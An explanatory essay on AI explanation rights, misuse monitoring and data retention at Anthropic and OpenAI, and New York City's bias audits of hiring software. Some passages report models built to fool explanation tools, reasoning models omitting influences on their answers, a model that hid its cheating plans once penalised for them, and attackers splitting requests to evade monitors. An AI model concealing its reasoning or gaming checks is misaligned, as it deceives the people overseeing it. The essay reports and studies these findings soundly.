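The bank's choice of reason matters if its file is wrong. Suppose Lena has actually been in her job for six years. If the bank cites her job history and tells her what it recorded, she can correct the file and get the loan. If it cites her income, which it recorded correctly, she has no reason to suspect a mistake. Because the formula is so simple, the bank could avoid this problem by sending her the whole points table and her entries in it. A separate part of Article 15 of the GDPR also lets her ask for a copy of the data.

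### Choosing or faking an explanation

Real models use dozens of interacting factors, which gives a lender far more explanations to choose from. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) applied four explanation methods to one prediction about one person and got four noticeably different sets of reasons. With a German credit dataset containing 20 facts per applicant, it found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. Even when two models made the same decision about a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for the other.

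Bordt and colleagues argue that this freedom makes after-the-fact explanations unsuitable when the two sides have opposing interests. A bank that expects a customer to challenge a refusal would prefer to give the reason that is hardest to challenge. It can do so without lying by choosing the method, its settings or the reference group, and nobody can prove the choice wrong when no single explanation is correct.

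A dishonest company could also design a biased model to fool the explanation software. Slack and colleagues did this with models that decided only by race or gender. LIME and SHAP test a model on altered copies of records, many of which don't look like real people, so the researchers trained a detector to tell real records from altered ones. Their model applied the biased rule to records that looked real and a harmless rule to those that looked altered, so the explanation software mostly tested the harmless rule.

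In one test, with records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, the biased rule labelled people high-risk if and only if they were African American. LIME listed an irrelevant factor as the main reason for every defendant in the test set. The disguise worked less well against SHAP, but it removed race from first place in 84% of cases when the harmless rule used one irrelevant factor, and in 67% when it used two. The version built to fool SHAP gave a different result from the biased rule in 9% of cases, because the detector sometimes misclassified real people as altered copies.

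This would be deliberate fraud, which an examiner could catch fairly simply by submitting realistic applications that differ only in race or gender and comparing the decisions. If the records look real, the disguised model should apply its biased rule to them. Bordt and colleagues recommend such direct testing even when nobody suspects fraud. Checking whether an explanation matches the model requires querying the model, and an examiner who can do that would do better to test the decisions and ignore the explanation.

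The argument is persuasive for regulators but less so for Lena, who can't query the bank's model. She needs to know what the bank recorded and which threshold she missed, and even a partial explanation can tell her that.

Engineers are in a better position than either, because they can run several explanation methods, compare the results and change the model. Bordt and colleagues accept that after-the-fact explanations are useful for this, but engineers still have to interpret them carefully. In one of the team's tests, the SHAP explanations for a breast cancer model that was 96% accurate were hard to distinguish from those for the same kind of model trained on random labels.

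### Whether explanations help reviewers

Explanations might also help a reviewer notice that a system is wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) tested this with about 100 people in each condition. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation.

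Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, people got 89% right without explanations and 88% with basic ones. On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, possibly because the AI's mistakes on them were obvious to most people.

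Showing people how a model works can also distract them from the details of the case. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Everyone got the same predictions, but only some could see the formula behind them. A few flats had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced these much too high. People who could see the formula were worse at correcting the mistake.

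The likely cause was information overload. When the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual layout, the difference essentially disappeared. People who saw the formula also did better in an experiment where they made their own estimate before seeing the model's. An employer could adopt both measures cheaply.

A newer experiment found that explanations improved decisions without helping people find errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People corrected 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, which was not a statistically significant difference. Overall accuracy rose because the AI was usually right and people followed it more. The same explanations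 could lower accuracy if the AI were worse than the people using it.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined studies covering 7,706 participants and found that adding explanations to AI advice improved performance only slightly. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes data in which explanations did not improve expert dermatologists' performance beyond the AI's advice alone.

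Explanations have clearer benefits in some tasks. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with an AI's help across five studies. Explanations reduced reliance on the AI's wrong answers when the maze was hard but the explanation was easy to check. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for being right. This suggests that people weigh the effort of checking against the reward, so a busy reviewer has little reason to read an explanation that takes as long to check as the original task takes to do.

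Explanations can also help by supplying facts that people would otherwise miss. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), a re-analysis of two earlier experiments, found that explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive text but hardly helped them judge whether a text was positive. In the second task, the explanations added little to what people could already see. This fits the child-welfare hotline, where staff noticed errors after hearing a call and reading the family's records.

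Learning from results may matter as much as the explanation. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies, comparing people working with an AI against whichever of the two did better alone. People who got explanations but never learned the right answers did worse with the AI by about 0.31 standard deviations. Those who got both did better by about 0.30, though the uncertainty range included zero. Only ten of the studies gave such feedback, and none varied it experimentally, so something else could explain the difference. Loan officers would find feedback hard to get, because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

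### Reasons written by language models

A language model can write a fluent reason for any decision, which makes the duty to explain easy to meet, but that reason may leave out what actually influenced the decision. Chen and colleagues (2025), researchers at Anthropic, tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the reasoning the model wrote before answering mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

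Other studies from the same year had more favourable results. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for contradictions without planting hints. For example, they asked models whether one thing was larger than another, then asked the reverse, and checked whether the models justified the same answer both times. GPT-4o mini did so at a rate of 13%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so at a rate of only 0.04% when it reasoned before answering. This doesn't contradict Chen's figure, because a model can be consistent and still leave out something that influenced its answer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that when hints were too complex to use without working through them, the written reasoning nearly always showed that the model had used them.

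These models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. METR's distinction is still useful, though, because written reasoning is more trustworthy when a model needs it to reach the answer, as with a long calculation. A preference for applicants from a certain neighbourhood requires no calculation, so a model could act on it and write only about income.

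A badly enforced right to an explanation could encourage false explanations. The EU court requires explanations to be both true and easy to understand. A regulator can judge whether an explanation is clear by reading it, but has to test the system to find out whether the explanation is true. If regulators only read explanations, a company that gives a clear but false one will look more compliant than a company that gives a true but confusing one. Training a model on readers' ratings of its explanations creates the same incentive, because readers can reward an explanation that sounds right without knowing whether it is true.

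A related danger is that a model trained not to give unwelcome reasons may still act on them. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote about its plans to cheat. When they penalised it for writing such plans, it learned to leave them out but continued to cheat. Likewise, if a lender penalised a model for mentioning a customer's neighbourhood, the model might stop mentioning it in letters but still use it in decisions.

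Persuasive writing doesn't seem to make up for this by helping the reader. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of the people who saw only an AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among those who also read a neutral explanation and lower among those who read a persuasive one.

Counterfactuals have an advantage because a regulator can test them one at a time. If letters to 200 applicants name the income at which the bank would have approved them, the regulator can enter those incomes, leave everything else unchanged and count the approvals. A language model might need several runs per applicant, since its answers can vary. The test would expose false counterfactuals, but it wouldn't show that the bank chose the most useful ones.

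### What explanation rights achieve

Defenders of these rights mostly want them so that people can challenge decisions, and the experiments on reviewers offer little evidence about that. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups, argues that people can't challenge an unfair or mistaken decision if they don't know why a company made it. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual for businesses from Austria's social affairs ministry, similarly says that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

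Many American credit reports contain mistakes that the person concerned can find. In a study published in 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission helped 1,001 consumers check their reports from the three main credit agencies. About a quarter found an error that might affect their credit score, and about a fifth got at least one report changed after disputing it. Roughly 5% had corrections large enough that they might qualify for cheaper credit. The study can't show how many people correct their files after a refusal letter, because its participants had help from the researchers and hadn't necessarily been refused anything.

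Disclosure can also expose a faulty system. Idaho used a formula to set budgets for the care of adults with developmental disabilities. When people whose budgets had fallen asked how it worked, the state at first treated it as a trade secret. They sued, obtained the formula and showed that it was unreliable. In 2016 a federal court ruled that the state's method violated their right to due process. A short letter listing the main factors would probably not have been enough to win the case, because the lawyers and their experts needed the formula and the data behind it.

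CK's case also revealed that the score she received contradicted the one that lost her the contract, a discrepancy that a reviewer inside the company might never have reported. The EU court held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain any such difference. Its ruling came more than five years after an Austrian court first found that the company owed her better information. Most people would have given up on a €10 phone contract by then, so regulators can't rely on individual complaints to find every fault.

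Some faults don't appear in individual cases. If a bank refuses loans to women more often than to equally reliable men, it may still send each woman it refuses an accurate letter about her income. She can check every figure and find nothing wrong, because the discrimination shows only when someone compares her result with other people's.

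## Data minimization and the monitoring of misuse

Privacy law requires organisations to hold as little personal data as they can and to delete it when they no longer need it. But a bank needs records on many applicants to check its lending for discrimination. Similarly, an AI company looking for misuse may need to keep conversations for weeks, because a request that seems harmless may be one step in an attack spread over that time. Data minimization and misuse monitoring conflicted in June 2026, when Anthropic began to keep conversations that some of its business customers had expected it to delete at once.

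### What the law requires

Data minimization, as set out in Article 5 of the GDPR, means that the personal data an organisation collects and keeps must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for a stated purpose. Under the article's separate duty of storage limitation, an organisation may keep data that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires. The GDPR doesn't set a number of days, so each organisation has to choose a period and be able to justify it.

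Early deletion protects people, since nobody can steal a record that no longer exists or obtain it through a court. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from August 2026, describes a court order in The New York Times' copyright suit that required OpenAI to preserve chat logs, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, under which an AI provider promises to delete prompts and replies as soon as it has processed a request.

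Recital 49 of the GDPR, one of the explanatory passages that precede its articles, also accepts that organisations have a legitimate interest in using personal data to protect networks and information, as far as this is "strictly necessary and proportionate". That fits a search for stolen passwords well but is less suited to a search for people trying to develop a biological weapon, which a company would have to justify under the GDPR's general provision on legitimate interests.

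Article 12 of the AI Act, by contrast, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, so that people can later trace how a system behaved and spot new risks. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The conflict with the GDPR is limited, because a log of events need not contain everything a person typed, and the six-month minimum applies only if data protection law doesn't provide otherwise. The logging duties are also among those postponed to December 2027, and they won't cover an ordinary chatbot or coding assistant unless someone uses it for a high-risk purpose. In the dispute of 2026, they did not require any AI developer to keep its customers' prompts.

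### Anthropic's 30-day rule

From 9 June 2026, Anthropic kept all prompts to its most capable models, and all their replies, for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the rule changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations the company already kept. The rule did affect organisations with zero data retention, which had to give that up to use those models.

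Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may reword a refused request hundreds of times until one version gets through. Attackers split espionage and extortion campaigns into many small tasks, often across several accounts. Someone using a stolen login may send requests that look ordinary until a monitor compares them with the account's usual traffic.

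A provider that deletes each request immediately cannot combine evidence from a user's successive requests. Suppose, using invented figures, that one user in 100,000 is an attacker, and that attackers are three times as likely as honest users to send a certain kind of request. After one such request, the chance that the sender is an attacker is still only about 3 in 100,000, and without earlier requests to compare, the provider's estimate stays there. If the provider keeps the requests and finds ten of this kind from the same user, each independent evidence, the odds rise by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and the chance is about 37%.

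*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The operation targeted about 50 organisations.

By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored conversations. If an automated system flagged one, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log they could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless it had flagged the content or was legally required to keep it. It could keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

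Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that businesses generally understood the case for data retention but found it difficult to accept. A company that lets a new vendor store its data must notify its customers, update contracts and meet internal requirements for storage and auditing. Many firms also follow strict rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and wanted their own trained and cleared staff to review flagged conversations. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests because doing so would have exposed its private questions.

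Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic had predicted that its retention rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". The company still called retention essential for catching attacks that span several requests.

### Monitoring data that the customer holds

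OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, took a different approach. On 19 August, its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across related requests while the customer keeps the data. OpenAI had the same worry as Anthropic. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another.

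OpenAI began rolling the system out on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's summary of OpenAI's technical guide. It works roughly as follows:

1. An automated classifier checks each request and refers suspicious ones for further analysis. A sampling rule picks out some others.
2. The system encrypts these prompts and replies and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage, where they stay for 30 days. The customer must not delete them sooner.
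3. OpenAI keeps an index of where the records are, but no copy. If the customer manages its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone can't open them.
4. Automated systems analyse related records together. If they find a risk, the customer gets a full alert, and OpenAI learns only its category and severity.

OpenAI can use that limited signal to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can appeal and may choose to share the conversation to support the appeal.

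Because the system stores only some requests, its ability to detect misuse depends on the classifier and the sampling rate. Suppose an attack takes 20 requests, the classifier flags none of them, and the sampling rule picks 5% of all traffic. The chance that at least two of the 20 are stored, where a monitor could connect them, is about 26%. A more sensitive classifier would raise that chance, but it would also store more innocent conversations.

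Anthropic changed its approach on 1 September, less than three months after its rule took effect. Its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards also let customers store the data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, while automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic. Anthropic sends its alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate. The alerts contain no prompts or replies, Pogorelec reports, and neither Anthropic's employees nor the cloud company's can review the conversations. (Anthropic calls each alert a "Safety Case", which is unrelated to the safety cases written for aircraft.) On Amazon Bedrock and in Google-managed deployments, the cloud company runs the monitoring itself.

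| Arrangement | Who stores the conversations | Who can read them | Who gets the alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic or the cloud company | Automated systems, and approved reviewers if something is flagged | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys | Automated systems and the customer | The customer, with a category and severity for OpenAI |
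| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | Automated systems and the customer | The customer |

Before Anthropic's new system reached public beta in late November, eligible customers could use the strongest models with zero data retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that checks on individual requests continued and that the company could withdraw the arrangement for misuse or other reasons. But for these customers, Anthropic had given up the monitoring across requests that it had called essential in August. Everyone else remained under the 30-day rule, still the default in November.

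### What outsiders can verify

Both companies promise that their employees can't see the data, but software has to decrypt a conversation to analyse it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that promising employees can't see something is different from promising the company's systems can't. A bank that controls the storage, keys and access logs can check a lot for itself, including when a person or program opens its files, but it can't easily check what the provider's software does with a conversation while analysing it.

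The promises also have exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because American law requires it to report them. According to its developer documentation, OpenAI may also withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer, for particular models, after written notice, if it considers this necessary to investigate or prevent a severe risk. Its staff may then read conversations that its classifiers flag.

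Neither company had published an independent audit when the comparison appeared in August. OpenAI has since published a technical white paper, but describing a monitoring system doesn't show that it catches attackers. To show that, someone would have to run a seeded test, with harmless imitations of attacks spread over several sessions and accounts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic did not disclose the length of its monitoring window, so customers can't tell what an attacker could hide by working slowly.

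Sending the alerts to the customer creates another weakness, because the response then depends on the customer. A bank with a large security team may investigate within the hour, while a smaller firm may leave the alert unread. If the customer is a front for the attackers, or if they have taken over its administrator's account, the alert goes to the attackers themselves. OpenAI has some protection against this because it still receives a limited signal and can suspend the account. Both companies also restrict these arrangements to eligible customers, which should exclude some of the riskiest ones.

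### How much of the conflict came from law

Several news reports blamed privacy law. Willing writes that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR, but cites no article or ruling. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* is more cautious and calls storage by the provider "awkward to sign off" under the GDPR and the rules on health and financial records.

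The second description is more accurate. The GDPR doesn't forbid a provider from keeping prompts for 30 days for security, and OpenAI's ordinary business customers already accept abuse-monitoring logs kept for up to 30 days. But a provider has to show that it needs the period it chose, and Help Net Security notes that Anthropic argued for storage over "a meaningful period of time" without explaining why that meant 30 days rather than ten or sixty.

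Some of the contractual trouble also comes from the law. Article 28 of the GDPR requires a company that handles personal data for a client to get the client's permission before passing the data to another company. If that permission is general, the company must tell the client before it adds or replaces such companies. A software firm that builds on Claude may therefore have to notify hundreds of clients. But an AI provider handles personal data even if it deletes every prompt immediately, so this duty exists with or without the 30-day retention period. Retention mainly changes what the firm has to tell its clients and whether it breaks a promise to them.

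The rules on privileged and non-public information are a firmer legal obstacle because they restrict who may read a document, not only how long it may be stored. A law firm can't let a stranger read a client's file just because a classifier flagged it. Both companies' new designs address this by preventing their own staff from reading such files.

Other refusals had little to do with privacy law. The ARC Prize Foundation's puzzles are not personal data, and it didn't want them to leak. Anthropic's quick retreat also suggests commercial pressure, since the GDPR had not changed between June and September but OpenAI had made a competing offer. Contracts, customers' caution and competition probably explain most of the conflict, with confidentiality law decisive for some banks, hospitals and law firms. Anthropic's rule was a generally lawful protective measure, but it was expensive to maintain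 if competitors didn't adopt it too.

The outcome may still be better than the original rule. If the new systems work as described, customers get monitoring across requests without the AI company holding a large store of sensitive conversations that would attract thieves. It is not yet known how well the systems work.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police. The case helps test whether privacy rules prevent companies from acting on warnings, because OpenAI had the data and its staff had read it.

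O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described what happened in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account. Human reviewers then considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned it, but found no "credible and imminent planning" of violence, which was the company's threshold for a referral. Giansante writes in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* that some employees had urged the company to contact the police.

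PIPEDA, Canada's federal privacy law for private companies, lets a company disclose personal information without consent to someone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. It also lets a company volunteer information to the authorities if it has reasonable grounds to believe the information relates to a crime that someone has committed or is about to commit. Neither provision requires disclosure, and Giansante argues that no clear legal framework required it either.

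OpenAI has not published the conversations, so outsiders can't judge whether they would have met either condition. But in the letter, O'Leary attributes the decision to the company's own threshold and does not claim that privacy law prevented a referral. OpenAI later relaxed its criteria to allow for users who never mention a target, a method or a time. O'Leary writes that the company would refer the same account to the police under the new criteria. Since OpenAI could relax its criteria without a change in the law, its earlier threshold seems to be the reason it did not refer the account.

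OpenAI also failed to notice the attacker's second account until the attacker's name became public, even though it has a system for detecting banned users who return. Keeping data across accounts is evidently not enough if the software fails to connect the accounts.

The result could have been different in a business deployment. If the same messages had passed through another company's chatbot under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI would have learned only the category and severity of the alert. The other company would have had to decide whether to call the police, possibly without trained reviewers or a policy for such cases.

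Canadian ministers threatened legislation. The law professor Michael Geist opposes a duty to report disturbing conversations at a low threshold. His *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* argues that such a duty would encourage companies to watch their users more closely and would expose innocent people to police investigations "or worse". The duty would also be hard to confine to chatbots, because email, text messages and stored documents also pass through technology companies. In *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Geist told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor and report on their emails, and that a chatbot is not much different.

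Sociologist Mike Zajko told BetaKit that police often lack the expertise to evaluate such material, some of which comes from people with mental health problems. He warned that a law written in response to one horrific crime may not prevent the next. OpenAI said that excessive enforcement can distress young people and their families.

The number of false reports would depend heavily on the threshold. Suppose a company flags 100,000 accounts a year for violent content, and ten of their owners are planning an attack. If a low threshold means it reports nine of the ten and 5% of the others, the police receive nine useful reports and about 5,000 mistaken ones. That might be worthwhile if the police quietly check whether each person has access to guns, but it would be much harder to defend if they sent armed officers to every home.

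Giansante accepts that no single failure causes such a crime but wants an enforceable duty to report. Banks must report suspicious transactions, and health professionals have duties to report dangerous patients, so Giansante sees no reason to let AI companies set their own standard and face no penalty for getting it wrong. The comparison with banks is imperfect, because a suspicious payment is usually easier to define than a worrying conversation. The argument about incentives is still strong, since a company may lose customers if it reports an innocent user but will rarely be found out if it stays silent.

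Geist instead proposes making companies publish their referral standards and annual totals of their reports to the authorities, and setting a common standard if theirs prove too strict. This would have let the government examine the threshold before the shooting, instead of summoning executives to explain it afterwards, though it would not have alerted anyone to the attacker. A legislature could require both publication and a narrow duty to report, and it could draft the duty better if it knew how many accounts meet each threshold.

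### Testing for bias with restricted data

The GDPR obstructs testing for discrimination more directly. Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveals ethnic origin, health, religion and several other sensitive traits, unless one of ten exceptions applies. Gender is not on the list, so a bank can compare its decisions on men and women fairly easily. To compare ethnic groups, it might have to ask applicants for explicit consent, and those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

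The bank could guess ethnicity from names and postcodes, but Article 9 would still apply, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that it covers information that reveals a sensitive trait indirectly. Wrong guesses can also make the gap between groups look smaller. Suppose a bank approves 80% of one group and 60% of another of equal size, and its software puts a fifth of each group in the wrong one. If these mistakes are unrelated to the lending decisions, the measured rates will be 76% and 64%, a gap of 12 percentage points instead of 20.

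There are good reasons for the restriction. The Dutch tax authority kept records of people's second nationality for years after it should have deleted them, and used nationality in a model that selected childcare-benefit claims for scrutiny. The Dutch data protection authority fined it €2.75 million in 2021. An organisation that holds sensitive data to test for discrimination could also use it to discriminate.

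The AI Act originally dealt with this in Article 10(5), an exception for providers of high-risk systems. They could use sensitive data only if it was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They had to restrict and document access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once they had corrected the bias or its retention period had ended.

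The exception originally left out deployers, the organisations that use high-risk AI systems, although an employer knows more about its applicants than the company that sold it the software. The 2026 amendments moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers, and to AI systems and models outside the high-risk category. The European Commission had also proposed replacing "strictly necessary" with "necessary", but the Parliament and the Council kept the stricter test.

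The wider exception permits testing but doesn't require anyone to collect the data, so an employer that would rather not know about a disparity can choose not to test. The safeguards also make repeated and independent tests harder. An employer that has deleted its applicants' ethnicity data can't use it to recheck the software after the next update. An outside auditor counts as another party, which complicates any European equivalent of New York City's bias audits of hiring software. One solution would be for the auditor to supply a program that runs on the employer's computers and returns only the selection rate for each group.

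## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City has required some employers to test their hiring software for discrimination, which the AI Act allows but does not require. The city's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial software. An employer whose published audit shows a large gap between groups can keep using the software and still comply.

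### What the law requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that uses statistics or machine learning to score, classify or recommend people for a job or promotion. It applies if the employer uses the output to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, even at the first screening. An employer that uses such a tool must:

- have an independent auditor test it for bias no more than a year before using it;
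- publish a summary of the results on its website; and
- tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool will assess.

The auditor can't have worked on the tool and can't hold a financial stake in the employer or the software company, although one of them normally pays for the audit. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

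### How the audit measures bias

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 50 men and 36 women. The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the highest rate of any group. The impact ratio for women is 0.72 (36% ÷ 50%).

Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage. This is a rule of thumb, not the legal definition of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, confirms that the law doesn't require employers to act on a bad result, though other laws still forbid discrimination.

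An employer could publish a poor audit result and keep using the tool. The department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) includes a sample audit of an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". The impact ratio is 0.82 for women overall but 0.33 for Asian women, because 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men. The example has only 12 Asian women, so one more high score would raise their rate by about eight percentage points. But the employer could keep the tool even if thousands of applicants produced the same ratios.

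The median is a poor cutoff for tools that give scores. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it. The impact ratio is then a perfect 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25, but the audit doesn't have to report it.

The ratio also leaves out several things that matter to applicants:

- **Job performance.** Software that picked people at random would have ratios close to 1.00 if enough people applied. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, writes as a former chair of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that civil rights law asks whether a screening device measures what the job requires.
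- **Age, disability and pregnancy.** The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity. The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* (2026) reports on a suit alleging that a large software company's tools discriminate against older and disabled applicants as well as minorities. A New York audit would not test for the first two.
- **Small groups.** An auditor may omit the ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.
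- **The rest of the hiring process.** Interviewers and other software may add to a gap or reduce it.

### What employers published

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the students found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. The sample was largely companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it mostly reflects professional jobs. The students didn't apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent by email.

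Wright and colleagues could not tell how many of the other 373 employers were breaking the law by not publishing an audit. Some may not have used such software, or may have decided that the law didn't cover it. Others may have hidden the audit deep in their websites, or paid for one and kept it private. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't identify those that don't.

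Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. This may be because employers with bad results kept them private. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit but declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues calculate a maximum fine of $547,500 a year for not publishing, whereas a published low ratio could help applicants or federal regulators bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

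For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every published audit. By November 2024 they had found 116, from about 2% of the Fortune 500 and some other organisations. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. Much of the difference between this and the earlier figure of 9 in 386 may come from counting audits instead of ratios. A full audit has about 23 ratios, one for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If 9 in 386 ratios are below 0.8 and they vary independently, about 42% of full audits will contain at least one low ratio.

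The data behind the ratios were often poor. About 16% of the reports used test data, which the rules allow when an employer has too few real records. Some of these audits used randomly generated scores, which can't show how the software treats real applicants.

Employers may also pool their records, even for different kinds of jobs. Suppose one employer supplies 200 of 20,000 records, and its software advances 50 of 100 men but only 10 of 100 women. If the software advances half of the men and half of the women at the other employers, this employer could lawfully publish the pooled ratio for women, 0.99, although its own ratio is 0.20. Gerchick and colleagues found that some employers' audits contained identical results, apparently because they drew on the same analysis.

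Many applicants don't give their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some of them. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the software selected *s*, and another *x* applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate lies between

*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

The department's example of a CV-screening tool has 390 Black applicants, of whom 170 advance, and 250 applicants of unknown race or sex. The published ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. If all 250 were Black, the ratio could be from 0.51 to 1.27, depending on how many of them advanced. Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. If those applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone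 else, the share of ratios that could have been below 0.8 would be 28%. The city doesn't let auditors infer applicants' race or sex when that data is missing.

### How an employer can fall outside the law

The department's rule defines "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. An employer's use of a tool is covered only if:

1. the employer relies on the tool's output and considers nothing else;
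2. it gives the output more weight than any other single criterion; or
3. it uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgment.

Suppose two employers buy the same hiring software. One gives the software's score a weight of 40% and the CV and interview 30% each, so it needs an audit. The other weights all three equally. Because the score doesn't outweigh any other criterion, the second employer needs no audit and doesn't have to notify applicants, as long as it doesn't use the score to overrule anyone.

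The weights may also understate the software's influence. If managers at the second employer give nearly everyone seven out of ten for the CV and the interview, while the software's scores range from one to ten, the software will decide who gets the job. The employer can avoid the audit in the same way that a company can avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions by adding a nominal human reviewer. Colorado's presumption about scores that the decision-maker saw is harder to avoid this way.

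Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies decide for themselves whether they meet the city's definition. Of the 26 employers that answered Wright and colleagues' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Some of the websites the students visited stated that the employer didn't rely "solely" on automated tools. That doesn't exempt an employer, because a tool can be the most important factor without being the only one.

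### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

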